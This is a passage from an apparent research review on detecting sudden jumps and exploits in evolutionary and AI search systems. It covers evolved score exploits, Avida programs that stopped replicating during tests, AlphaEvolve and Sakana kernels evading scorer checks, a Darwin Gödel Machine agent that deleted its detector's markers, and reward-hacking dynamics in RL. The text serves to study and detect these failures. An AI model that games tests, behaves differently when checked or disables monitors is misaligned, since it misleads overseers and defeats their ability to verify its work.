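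Arms races may make outcomes more predictable than their timing. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight in shared memory. Each new program faced all the previous ones. Independent runs converged on similar behaviour as their programs became more robust.

### Measuring whether novelty continues

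Ray described evolution in Tierra as open-ended. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed statistics that can test such claims, and *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses them to sort evolving systems into three classes.

The researcher first chooses which components to track, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component $i$ has a counter $a_i$ that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. If $D$ components are present, mean activity and new activity are

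$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i .$$

Mean activity measures how long the current components have lasted. New activity counts only those that have recently reached an age that suggests they are useful. To find that age, the researcher runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same numbers of births and deaths but random selection. The limits $a_0$ and $a_1$ lie on either side of the age at which a component is equally likely to come from the real run or the shadow.

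| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at moderate mutation rates and with frequent interactions |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo, a model in which agents fight, trade and mate, never reached class 3 (unbounded activity) at any setting that Bedau and colleagues tried. The fossil record did in two datasets, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Tierra did not show unbounded activity either. *Creativity in Evolution* suggests a possible reason. Tierra's programs can interact in only a few ways, and its innovations are either ways of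 living off other programs or more efficient ways of copying.

In a Class 2 system, new components still appear and last, but the total doesn't keep growing. Such a system could therefore continue to have jumps, as long as new abilities replaced old ones.

### Objections to the test

Under this definition, a quantity is "unbounded" only if its maximum grows at least in proportion to time, so diversity that grew forever with the square root of time would count as bounded. No finite run can show whether a quantity is unbounded, because the definition concerns behavior as time goes to infinity.

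The comparison with fossils is also uneven because Bedau and colleagues had no neutral shadow for the history of life. They assumed instead that any family in the fossil record had persisted because it was well adapted. They acknowledge that recent fossils are easier to find, which could make diversity seem to grow more than it did.

Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb, an artificial system that has since passed the test. Geb has up to 400 agents, whose neural networks decide when to move, mate or kill. It passed because mean activity kept rising, although diversity stayed bounded. Channon then criticised the test because a single component that never disappears can raise the mean forever, and because over millions of steps the shadow drifts away from the system it is supposed to match. When he reset the shadow to the real population every 1,000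 steps and added the median as a check, Geb still passed.

That result is hard to dismiss as a statistical artifact. Channon also reports that the researchers Stout and Spector tried and failed to make unlifelike systems pass the revised test. But Geb's agents can have at most 20 neurons each, so passing the test does not require abilities to grow without limit. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available but notes that it doesn't distinguish novelty that builds on earlier innovations from novelty that doesn't.

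A deeper problem is that the researcher has to choose the components in advance. *TerraLingua* (2026) and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argue that open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody anticipated. Bedau and colleagues reply that a major innovation should usually leave traces at other levels. The origin of multicellular life, for example, would show up in a count of cell types. This is reasonable for detecting an innovation afterwards, but the traces would have to appear before the innovation to serve as a warning.

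### Have newer systems passed the limit?

Recent results depend on what the researchers measure. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) describes complexity plateaus as the usual outcome in artificial evolution. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) found a plateau in a system with no fitness function. Seven of 12 runs remained active, with typically at least 10% of genetic changes lasting more than 500 generations. Yet in all seven, the complexity of the agents' traits levelled off between 140 and 155 on a compression-based measure.

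Sharma then let agents change their surroundings by releasing a chemical. Agents in a control group took the same penalty as those that released the chemical, but released nothing. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the two groups had identical complexity scores. No Genesis experiment has met Sharma's criterion for open-ended growth.

Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, report unbounded growth in the size of self-copying patterns. They score patterns of any size with a hash function, which turns any input into an effectively arbitrary number, so a larger pattern with a higher score may always exist. But a larger pattern isn't necessarily able to do anything new, so this is weak evidence that abilities would keep growing.

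The same model has a sudden transition to runaway growth in pattern size. It picks competitors by choosing occupied cells at random, so a pattern with twice as many cells competes twice as often, which gives larger patterns an advantage. On a grid 100 cells wide, Horiguchi and Sayama saw this transition in only one of 1,800 runs. On much larger grids, they found that the size of the space controls whether it happens. A developer who tested only small versions could easily have concluded that the system had no such jump.

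A slowdown is a poor reason to stop watching for jumps, because some of Ray's populations stayed at about the same genome length for more than a billion instructions before they jumped. If jumps do become rarer as a run goes on, a larger share of the alarms from the same warning sign will be false.

Activity statistics can't give advance warning, because an innovation has to last for some time before it counts. In one Echo run of 5 million steps, the threshold was about 210,000 steps, or 4% of the run. Four percent of Ray's longest run would be about 120 million instructions, but the shift to longer genomes took at most 2 million.

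## Evolved exploits of scores, simulators and tests

An exploit and a genuine new ability can look the same on a plot of fitness, because both raise the score. An observer has to look at what the program does to tell them apart. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand stories of surprises in digital evolution, many of them about exploits. Most of the stories include little about the scores before the exploit, but a few have enough detail to consider what an observer could have noticed and when.

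### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. Sims wanted them to find ways of moving over land, so the fitness function measured each creature's average ground speed during a simulated life of ten seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Lehman and colleagues report that the falling creatures reached high speeds, but give no scores before or after.

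The exploit could have grown gradually. When a rigid tower $h$ metres tall topples, its centre moves sideways by about $h/2$ metres, so its average speed over ten seconds is about $h/20$ metres per second. Each small increase in height raises the score slightly, so selection can move in small steps from squat bodies to tall ones. A log of body height would probably have shown the exploit developing, but the observer would have had to guess that height mattered. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before the simulation started to reward movement.

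Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and they exploited two scores in a row. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to measuring how high the creature lifted the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores were now nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched these creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads, which tipped over and swung their feet into the air.

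The towers were a useful warning of the poles, because both exploits depended on a tall body. An observer who began tracking body height after the towers appeared would have had a good chance of noticing the poles.

### Deleted answers and an overflowing brake

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, even though they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing.

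In this jump, one program raised the scores of its peers as well as its own, whereas the takeovers in the bit-string population depended on one lineage outbreeding the others. When programs without a recent common ancestor all improve at once, the scoring has probably changed. An experimenter could check by rescoring the original faulty program, which would now get full marks too.

That check only works after the exploit has appeared. Before the run, an experimenter could have noticed that the programs had permission to delete the files that determined their scores. Simple trials would have revealed other GenProg exploits in advance. One test of a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed. When another project limited processor use, programs evolved to sleep forever, which used no processor time.

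The exploit in Robert Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) came from the simulator. The task is to stop an aircraft that has hooked onto a cable. A program sets the brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. The simulator adds penalties for stopping in the wrong place and for putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so a perfect program scores zero.

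Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Solutions that did not use an exploit performed much worse. Feldt published 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations. The best final program failed 392 of 10,000 test cases, and the average one failed about 13% of them.

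Unlike Sims's towers, this exploit had no gradual path of improving scores. A force just below the storage limit would receive heavy penalties, while one just above it could avoid them entirely. But Feldt's programs could multiply numbers, and a random program that does this several times can produce enormous values, which may be why the exploit appeared so early. Checking the brake pressure would have revealed an absurd value, but only after the exploit had appeared.

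Feldt calls the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" because it evaluates every program. More test cases in the same simulator could easily repeat the same error. In a follow-up analysis of 400 programs, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) found that none had exceeded the cable's force limit and suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. Since a force calculation had already overflowed, this result is also a reason to check the simulator.

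### The Q*bert bug

The best record of scores comes from the Atari game Q*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple form of digital evolution to train a neural network to play it. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of the network and ran each one through a game. It then moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

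In one run, the network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the researchers could not explain why. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The previous record for a computer player was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues.

Other systems set that record, so it was not this run's score before the jump. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three runs and saved a copy of each network in the first fifth of training. They then tested the early and final networks in 30 games each.

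| | Highest average | Middle average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early networks | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Final networks | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |

The columns rank the averages and don't follow individual runs, so they don't show which early network came from the run that found the bug, but that network averaged no more than 8,000. Each early network also got the same score in all 30 of its games, so these tests showed no sign of the bug.

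Even the final tests might not have revealed the exploit, because the best network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games. At that rate, one game would have had a 27% chance of revealing it, and five games a 79% chance. During training, the researchers played two games per round with the current network, which would have revealed the final network's exploit 46% of the time. They also smoothed the training curves before publishing them.

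A log of the altered copies' top scores might have shown the bug many rounds before the network triggered it regularly. A copy that triggered the bug would have stood out in the log but moved the network only slightly, because the update depended only on how the copies ranked. The best copy received about 8% of the weight whether it won by one point or by a million. The published curves cover only the network itself.

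In another Q*bert exploit, the player repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the platforms by jumping off with it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the player loses a life each time but scores enough points to earn a new one. Lehman and colleagues report instead that the game fails to count the lost life. So researchers may disagree about how an exploit works even after seeing it.

### Scores that were too good

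Researchers noticed several of these exploits because the scores were suddenly or implausibly good. Such scores reveal an exploit only after it has appeared, so they do not forecast it. Detecting it then can still be useful if the exploit has not spread far or if the run is only a simulation.

People can also miss an exploit when they are hoping for a high score. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They were delighted with the scores until a specialist saw the proposed structures and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement placed every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different physical law.

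A surprisingly good result can also be genuine. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved Avida programs to follow a trail of nutrients. The programs could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. One program got a perfect score because it had evolved a way to count its steps and stopped at the right place.

A high-scoring program that seems too simple for its task may be using an exploit that the score alone wouldn't reveal. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but some networks performed very well with almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, and a network could exploit this by reversing its response after each reward or punishment.

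Babak Hodjat saw the same sign in a system learning to route signals, when one solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected to find a bug, but the solution passed a test of every possible case. It relied on the order in which the system applied its rules. Excessive simplicity was a reason to investigate in both experiments, but in Hodjat's it was a false alarm.

Unusually slow progress can also reveal a fault in a simulator. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm, one set of experiments took five times as long as earlier ones. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers got around this by whipping the elbow back and forth until the whole arm turned. A plot of final scores would not have shown the fault, because the arm still reached its targets.

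### Programs that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's experiment in Avida shows how a safety check can select for programs that evade it. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates. But Avida programs also evolve to replicate faster by performing rewarded functions, which would have made adaptation to mutation hard to isolate.

To prevent this, Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest.

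Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. These programs appeared unable to replicate in the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

The system deleted mutants that were faster in both environments but kept those that were faster only in the population, which then left more offspring than the rest. Deletion and ordinary competition together favoured programs that behaved differently in the two environments, and the programs did not need any concept of a test to do so.

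The average replication rate could rise noticeably only once such programs had started to spread. Comparing each program's test result with its record of offspring in the population could have revealed the first one as soon as it reproduced. Many mutants don't replicate in a test because the mutation has broken them, but broken programs don't leave offspring in the population either. A program that failed to replicate in the test and then had offspring must have behaved differently in the two places.

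Ofria next changed the test inputs so that they had the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Programs could no longer react to a fixed set of inputs, but they could use the randomness to perform a rewarded function only some of the time. Suppose that the function doubles a program's replication rate and that a mutant performs it with probability $q$, independently each time. Then

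$$\text{chance of passing one test} = 1-q, \qquad \text{average replication rate} = 1+q,$$

where 1 is the parent's rate.

| Mutant's behaviour | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests | Average replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always performs the function | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Performs it half the time | 50% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| Performs it 5% of the time | 95% | 60% | 1.05 |
| Stops only for the original fixed inputs | 100% with those inputs | 100% with those inputs | 2 |

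Matching the inputs stopped programs that always performed the function and removed the cue that had let others pass every time. But the system tested a mutant only when the mutation occurred. A mutant that performed the function half the time had an even chance of passing, and its offspring without new mutations could then replicate faster without another test. For such mutants, the test only doubled the average wait until one passed.

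Repeated tests would have caught most of these mutants but missed those that performed the function rarely, and even a 5% advantage compounds over many generations.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because it measured the replication rate that gave a program its advantage. A program could pass the separate test by slowing down there and still replicate quickly in the population. Under lineage tracking, it could avoid removal only by giving up that advantage and replicating no faster than its ancestors.

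Comparing a program with all its ancestors also prevents small gains from accumulating. If every mutant could replicate 1% faster than its parent without being removed, 70 such mutations in a row would double the replication rate.

Ofria's solution worked because Avida can record every birth and the behaviour Ofria wanted to prevent was fast replication itself. If programs had instead evolved a rare, unwanted action that didn't affect how fast they replicated, tracking replication rates would not have revealed it.

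### When nobody selects for evasion

Programs can evolve to behave differently in a test even when the experimenter doesn't remove those that do well in it. In the polynomial experiment by Cicala and colleagues, this happened because a long running time in the test lowered a successful program's chance of interacting.

During the test, register D, a storage slot in the processor, held the input, a number from 0 to 15. During interactions, it always started at zero. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to stop early when register D was not zero and keep running when it was zero. Some programs used the same register to skip their copying code during the test. This saved 32 to 46 steps, which at the standard penalty raised their chance of interacting by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

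The test's only error was to underestimate how long the programs that passed would run in an interaction. It didn't overestimate their ability to calculate, since they still gave the right answers. In Ofria's experiment, the test mismeasured the one quantity it was meant to control.

Stopping only during the test became more common as Cicala and colleagues increased the penalty for running time, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.21 across 800 runs. Most programs probably had little to gain from distinguishing the test from normal running, because a program that has already copied itself can safely stop in either.

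To find programs that did, Cicala and colleagues took each program that gave a correct answer and tested it under both conditions, changing only the value in register D. This method works well when the experimenter knows the cue. They did this only at the end of the runs, so there is no record of when the behaviour first appeared or how it spread.

An observer could have identified register D as a possible cue before the experiment began, because its value differed by design between tests and interactions. But giving it random values during interactions would have left another cue, because the second half of the memory contained only zeros at the start of each test but another program in an interaction. Programs could read that half, so their behaviour could have come to depend on it instead.

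### How often exploits occur

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions they had requested through researchers' mailing lists in the field. Some of the stories describe legitimate solutions or similarities to biology rather than exploits. The collection is strong evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of digital evolution, but it has no count of runs without exploits, so it can't show how often they occur. It also contains few measurements over time.

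The stories can tell us only so much about warning signs because the researchers were collecting surprises. An exploit that someone foresaw and prevented would not have been much of a surprise, and nobody could submit one they had never noticed. Most of the stories mention no warnings, but that is weak evidence that there were none.

Lehman and colleagues caution that, in hindsight, people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was. Body height and file permissions are obvious things to check after reading about Sims's towers and GenProg's deleted files, but before those runs they would have been two items on a long list of possible problems.

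Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would give a better estimate of how common surprises are, but it would miss exploits that nobody noticed. Repeated runs with complete logs would be more informative. In the Q*bert study, one of three runs with the same settings ended with a network that could trigger the million-point bug. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

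## Evolutionary search with language models

GenProg, whose programs deleted their own answer files, edits code at random. In newer systems a language model writes the edits, while a scorer still determines which programs survive. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one that they built at Google DeepMind. It repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a program from a database, along with a few others, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
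2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the program.
3. The user's scoring function runs the changed program and grades it.
4. The program goes into the database, which favours high scores but also preserves variety.

A language model can change much more of a program at once than random mutation can. In the Avida case study, the last two mutations before EQU happened one after the other, and the first halved the program's fitness. A model could make both changes in one edit, along with dozens of others. The less fit intermediate program would never exist, so researchers couldn't check it for signs that might have warned them of the jump.

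The model also brings knowledge from its training, so the odds of a discovery depend on the model and the prompt as well as on the programs in the database. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. In such a set, every point of a finite grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. On a grid of $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The researchers then ran it again with a prompt saying that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small fixed fraction of that number, and eventually sets that matched it. Tracking only the programs would not have revealed that the new prompt caused this jump.

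### AlphaEvolve's progress and its scorers

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, and the changes took 15 mutations. The number of multiplications can only fall in whole steps, but the score also included the share of random starting points from which the program reached its lowest number. That share could have risen gradually before the number fell, which makes it a natural candidate for a warning sign. However, the published results list only the final numbers of multiplications.

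The published progress curves don't show whether scores rose in steps, because each one averages over several problems and three runs. If every run stays flat and then jumps once at a random time, the average can still climb smoothly. Georgiev and colleagues' curves have the same limitation because they average over 10 to 100 runs. According to *math discovery at scale*, their repository includes a record of how the tool's outputs evolved, which would be a better place to look for jumps.

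Earlier programs mattered to later gains. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the initial program instead of evolved ones, results were significantly worse. That comparison doesn't show whether low-scoring ancestors mattered, because it removed the high-scoring ones too.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose answers a computer can grade, and the choice of score affects how much progress an observer can see. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. An observer can also use such a score to see the cylinders getting closer before they touch, while a count of touching cylinders would not have changed until two of them met.

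AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scorers. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them would pass. An experimenter could anticipate this exploit by reading the scoring code, and catch it during the run by checking high-scoring functions at more points.

Finding the right score can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state.

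Google's engineers left less room for exploits when they used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs calculations on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve could change the kernel's rule for dividing a matrix multiplication into blocks, but not the multiplication itself. The evolved rule made kernels 23% faster on average. The engineers kept half of the real input shapes out of the search so they could test the rule on them.

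### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent consists of a language model and software that gives the model tools and instructions. The software evolves, but the model's weights stay fixed. In each iteration, an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The system then tests the copy on coding tasks.

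*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran this for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, so the gains were not just an exploit of one benchmark.

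The system archives every agent that can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance. In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents before the lineage went on to reach new highs.

These dips are weaker evidence for the value of low-scoring ancestors than they seem. Most agents were tested on only 60 tasks. For an agent that solves 40% of them on average, chance gives the score a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, so a small dip may not mean the agent was worse. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did worse. But that version always modified its latest agent, however bad, so the comparison doesn't show how well the system would have done by always modifying its best one.

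Knowing which feature an agent planned to add wouldn't have been enough to predict a jump. Agent 24 gained a command that replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and many later improvements built on it. Agent 6 had also added finer editing, with commands for editing lines and single pieces of code. Zhang and colleagues report that different implementations of the same goal can perform very differently.

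A 2026 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure closer to potentiation. It guides evolution by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)). This could identify a promising agent whose own score is low, but only after it has some descendants. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026)), so an observer would have to track changes to that procedure as well as to the agents.

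### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in the language model. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the log whenever the model actually used a tool. These markers appeared in the model's input, and the model copied them when it invented a tool call. A marker in the model's own text therefore indicated an invented call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn two points on each, one for having no detected inventions and, if it earned that point, another for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was its average across the three tasks.

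After 150 iterations, the two best agents had very similar scores:

| Agent | Score out of 2 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Reduced the fault without, in the researchers' judgement, exploiting the score |
| 114 | 2.00 | Removed the markers, so the detector had nothing to find |

With three tasks, a score of 1.67 is five points out of six, so the exploit gained only one point over the partial fix. Agent 114 was only two modifications from the start of the run. Successful lineages in this kind of search are often short, so a perfect score after so few changes isn't necessarily suspicious.

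The exploit was visible in the code before the score changed. The system finishes each modification before it tests the new agent, and in the recorded changes, agent 114's parent deleted the lines that wrote the markers. A comment beside the new code mentions replacing "text markers" with a structured format. The agents' instructions prohibited changing the markers, so a simple automatic check could have stopped the new agent before it got a score. This would have given one evaluation of lead time, enough for a computer to act.

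Such a check protects only what the experimenter has thought of. The researchers had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that exploits were more common when the code was visible. On the way to agent 96, the system also tried deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. The researchers don't count this as an exploit, although it also removes the text the detector looks for.

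### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The company Sakana AI also wanted to speed up kernels with its CUDA Engineer, but in this system the language models wrote the whole kernel. The system translated ordinary AI code into kernels for graphics chips and then evolved faster versions. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented it on 20 February 2025. Import AI (2025) quotes the team's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library.

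Outside users soon tested the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, which also reports the slowdown. By 22 February, Sakana had confirmed that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the scorer, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company credited readers such as the X user @main_horse with the discovery.

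The outside tests covered only finished kernels, so they do not show whether speeds rose in steps or whether slower ancestors led to the fastest kernels. But they show that the exploit could be detected from the kernels. A second, independently written test of each record-breaking kernel could have revealed it during the run, as soon as a kernel passed one test and failed the other. A reported hundredfold speed-up was also a reason to check, as the implausible scores were in older experiments.

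Later systems try to prevent such exploits by limiting what the agents can edit. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents can change only the kernel, not the test code or data. They might still write a kernel that exploits a flaw in the test code.

### Runs with published lineages

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether scores rise in steps. Its published data include every program, score, prompt and parent from 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 16 mathematics and programming problems, with 100 iterations each.

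Pelleriti and colleagues call the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The best program typically had only four to six ancestors, while most of the other programs led nowhere. The best program appeared about three quarters of the way through the median run on mathematics problems and halfway through on programming problems. With so few steps between the first program and the best one, an observer has few chances to see a trend.

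The researchers also ran a one-step replay experiment. They gave a model the same prompt ten more times at each of 36 points where a run had set a new best score. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they typically reached 76% of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. That conclusion is too strong, because the previous best program may already have scored more than 76% of the new best. In one case the replays reached 96%, which the researchers class as a return to the parent. Estimating how likely a jump was would require counting the replays that beat the previous best.

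A more promising measurement is how much a program improves when only its numbers change. A standard optimiser tried 24 settings of the numerical constants in each of 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs. For 13 of them, this matched or beat the best score that the run ever reached. A tuning test could therefore show partway through a run that a much higher score is within reach, but not that the run will reach it. On one geometry problem, the run ended at 0.521, although tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

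The type of edit gives a hint just before the score rises. Edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score compared with other edits. If 20% of other edits raise it, about 47% of these would. However, a language model labelled the edits, and this was the only category where its labels did not agree well with human labels. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, but this share grew in 118 of the 121 runs, so its growth can't show which runs are about to improve.

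Two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the programming problems, despite better public scores. On one problem, one system's hidden rating rose by 1,606 points and another's fell by 1,610. An experimenter can use hidden tests throughout a run, as long as the results don't influence which programs survive. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes this kind of comparison across thousands of runs with three language models, which is the scale needed to estimate hit rates and false alarms.

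### Competing programs in Core War

Kumar and colleagues provide a better test of whether weaker programs help later ones. Their system sorts Core War programs by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, then keeps the best program of each kind, even if it is much weaker than the best overall. When the researchers kept only the best program overall, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

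The experiment also shows that a narrow test can give a misleading score. Programs the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of human-written opponents on average. Programs evolved for 1,000 iterations, each against a single opponent, together beat 89.1% of the opponents, but a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9%. In the full system, where each new program faced all previous winners, this share rose over successive rounds. That trend is an average over 96 runs, so it could hide jumps in individual runs.

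Kumar and colleagues could partly predict a program's strength from its code before it fought. They converted each program's code into a list of numbers and fitted a linear model, which explained 46% of the variation in how many of 317 human-written programs the program would beat or tie with. If close relatives were in both the training and the test data, the accuracy on a new lineage would be lower. Forecasting a jump is also harder than this test, because the model would have to identify a program stronger than any in its training data.

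## Reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, so the model's own behaviour evolves, whereas AlphaEvolve and similar systems keep the weights fixed and select among programs. The replicator equation describes how fast a hack spreads if it earns more reward than honest attempts.

### How reward changes the frequency of a hack

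Let $p$ be the share of outputs that use the hack and $a$ its reward advantage, meaning how much more it earns than the average honest output. With only these two kinds of output, the hack beats the overall average by $(1-p)a$, so the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,a .$$

Growth is slow at first because there are few hacks to reinforce, and slow at the end because there are few honest outputs left to replace. In between, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by the same factor in every unit of time. Going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore takes

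$$t = \frac{1}{a}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right].$$

With $a = 1$, a hack that starts at 0.1% takes about 4 time units to reach 5% and only 2.9 more to reach 50%.

| Frequency of the hack | Time since 0.1% | Time left until 50% | Hacks in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 50 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 0 | 500 |

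Counting rare cases can reveal a warning sign that an average score hides. Suppose that honest attempts pass half the time, the hack always passes, and the developer samples 1,000 outputs per step. When the hack reaches 1% of outputs, it has raised the pass rate by only half a percentage point, while the pass rate fluctuates by about 1.6 points by chance. An increase from one hack to ten is much easier to notice.

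The count's accuracy depends on the detector. If the detector catches every hack but also flags 1% of the other outputs, the number of flags rises from about 11 to about 20 over the same period.

How well the equation applies depends on the training method. In the limit of small steps, it is exact for cross learning. It is also exact in that limit for natural policy gradient if the model has a separate adjustable number for each behaviour, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows. Natural policy gradient corrects each update for how strongly the weights affect the probabilities. With larger steps, it multiplies each behaviour's probability by a factor that depends on that behaviour's reward and then rescales all the probabilities, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) explains. The formula for $t$ still holds at the end of every step if the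 advantage is constant.

Plain gradient ascent gives rare behaviour a weaker push. For two behaviours, a lemma in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* implies

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,a .$$

With $a=1$, going from 0.1% to 5% now takes about 494 time units, but going from 5% to 50% takes only 12 more, so an alarm set at 5% would go off very late in the process.

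For language models, both equations are approximations. The same weights produce the outputs for every prompt, so rewarding a hack on one problem can make it more common on others. The advantage also changes as the model gets better at the honest task. Many developers use GRPO, which compares each output only with others in a group generated for the same prompt. A group without a hack doesn't directly reinforce hacking. If 0.1% of outputs contain the hack, about 1.6% of groups of 16 include at least one such output, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64.

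### Testing the equation on a planted hack

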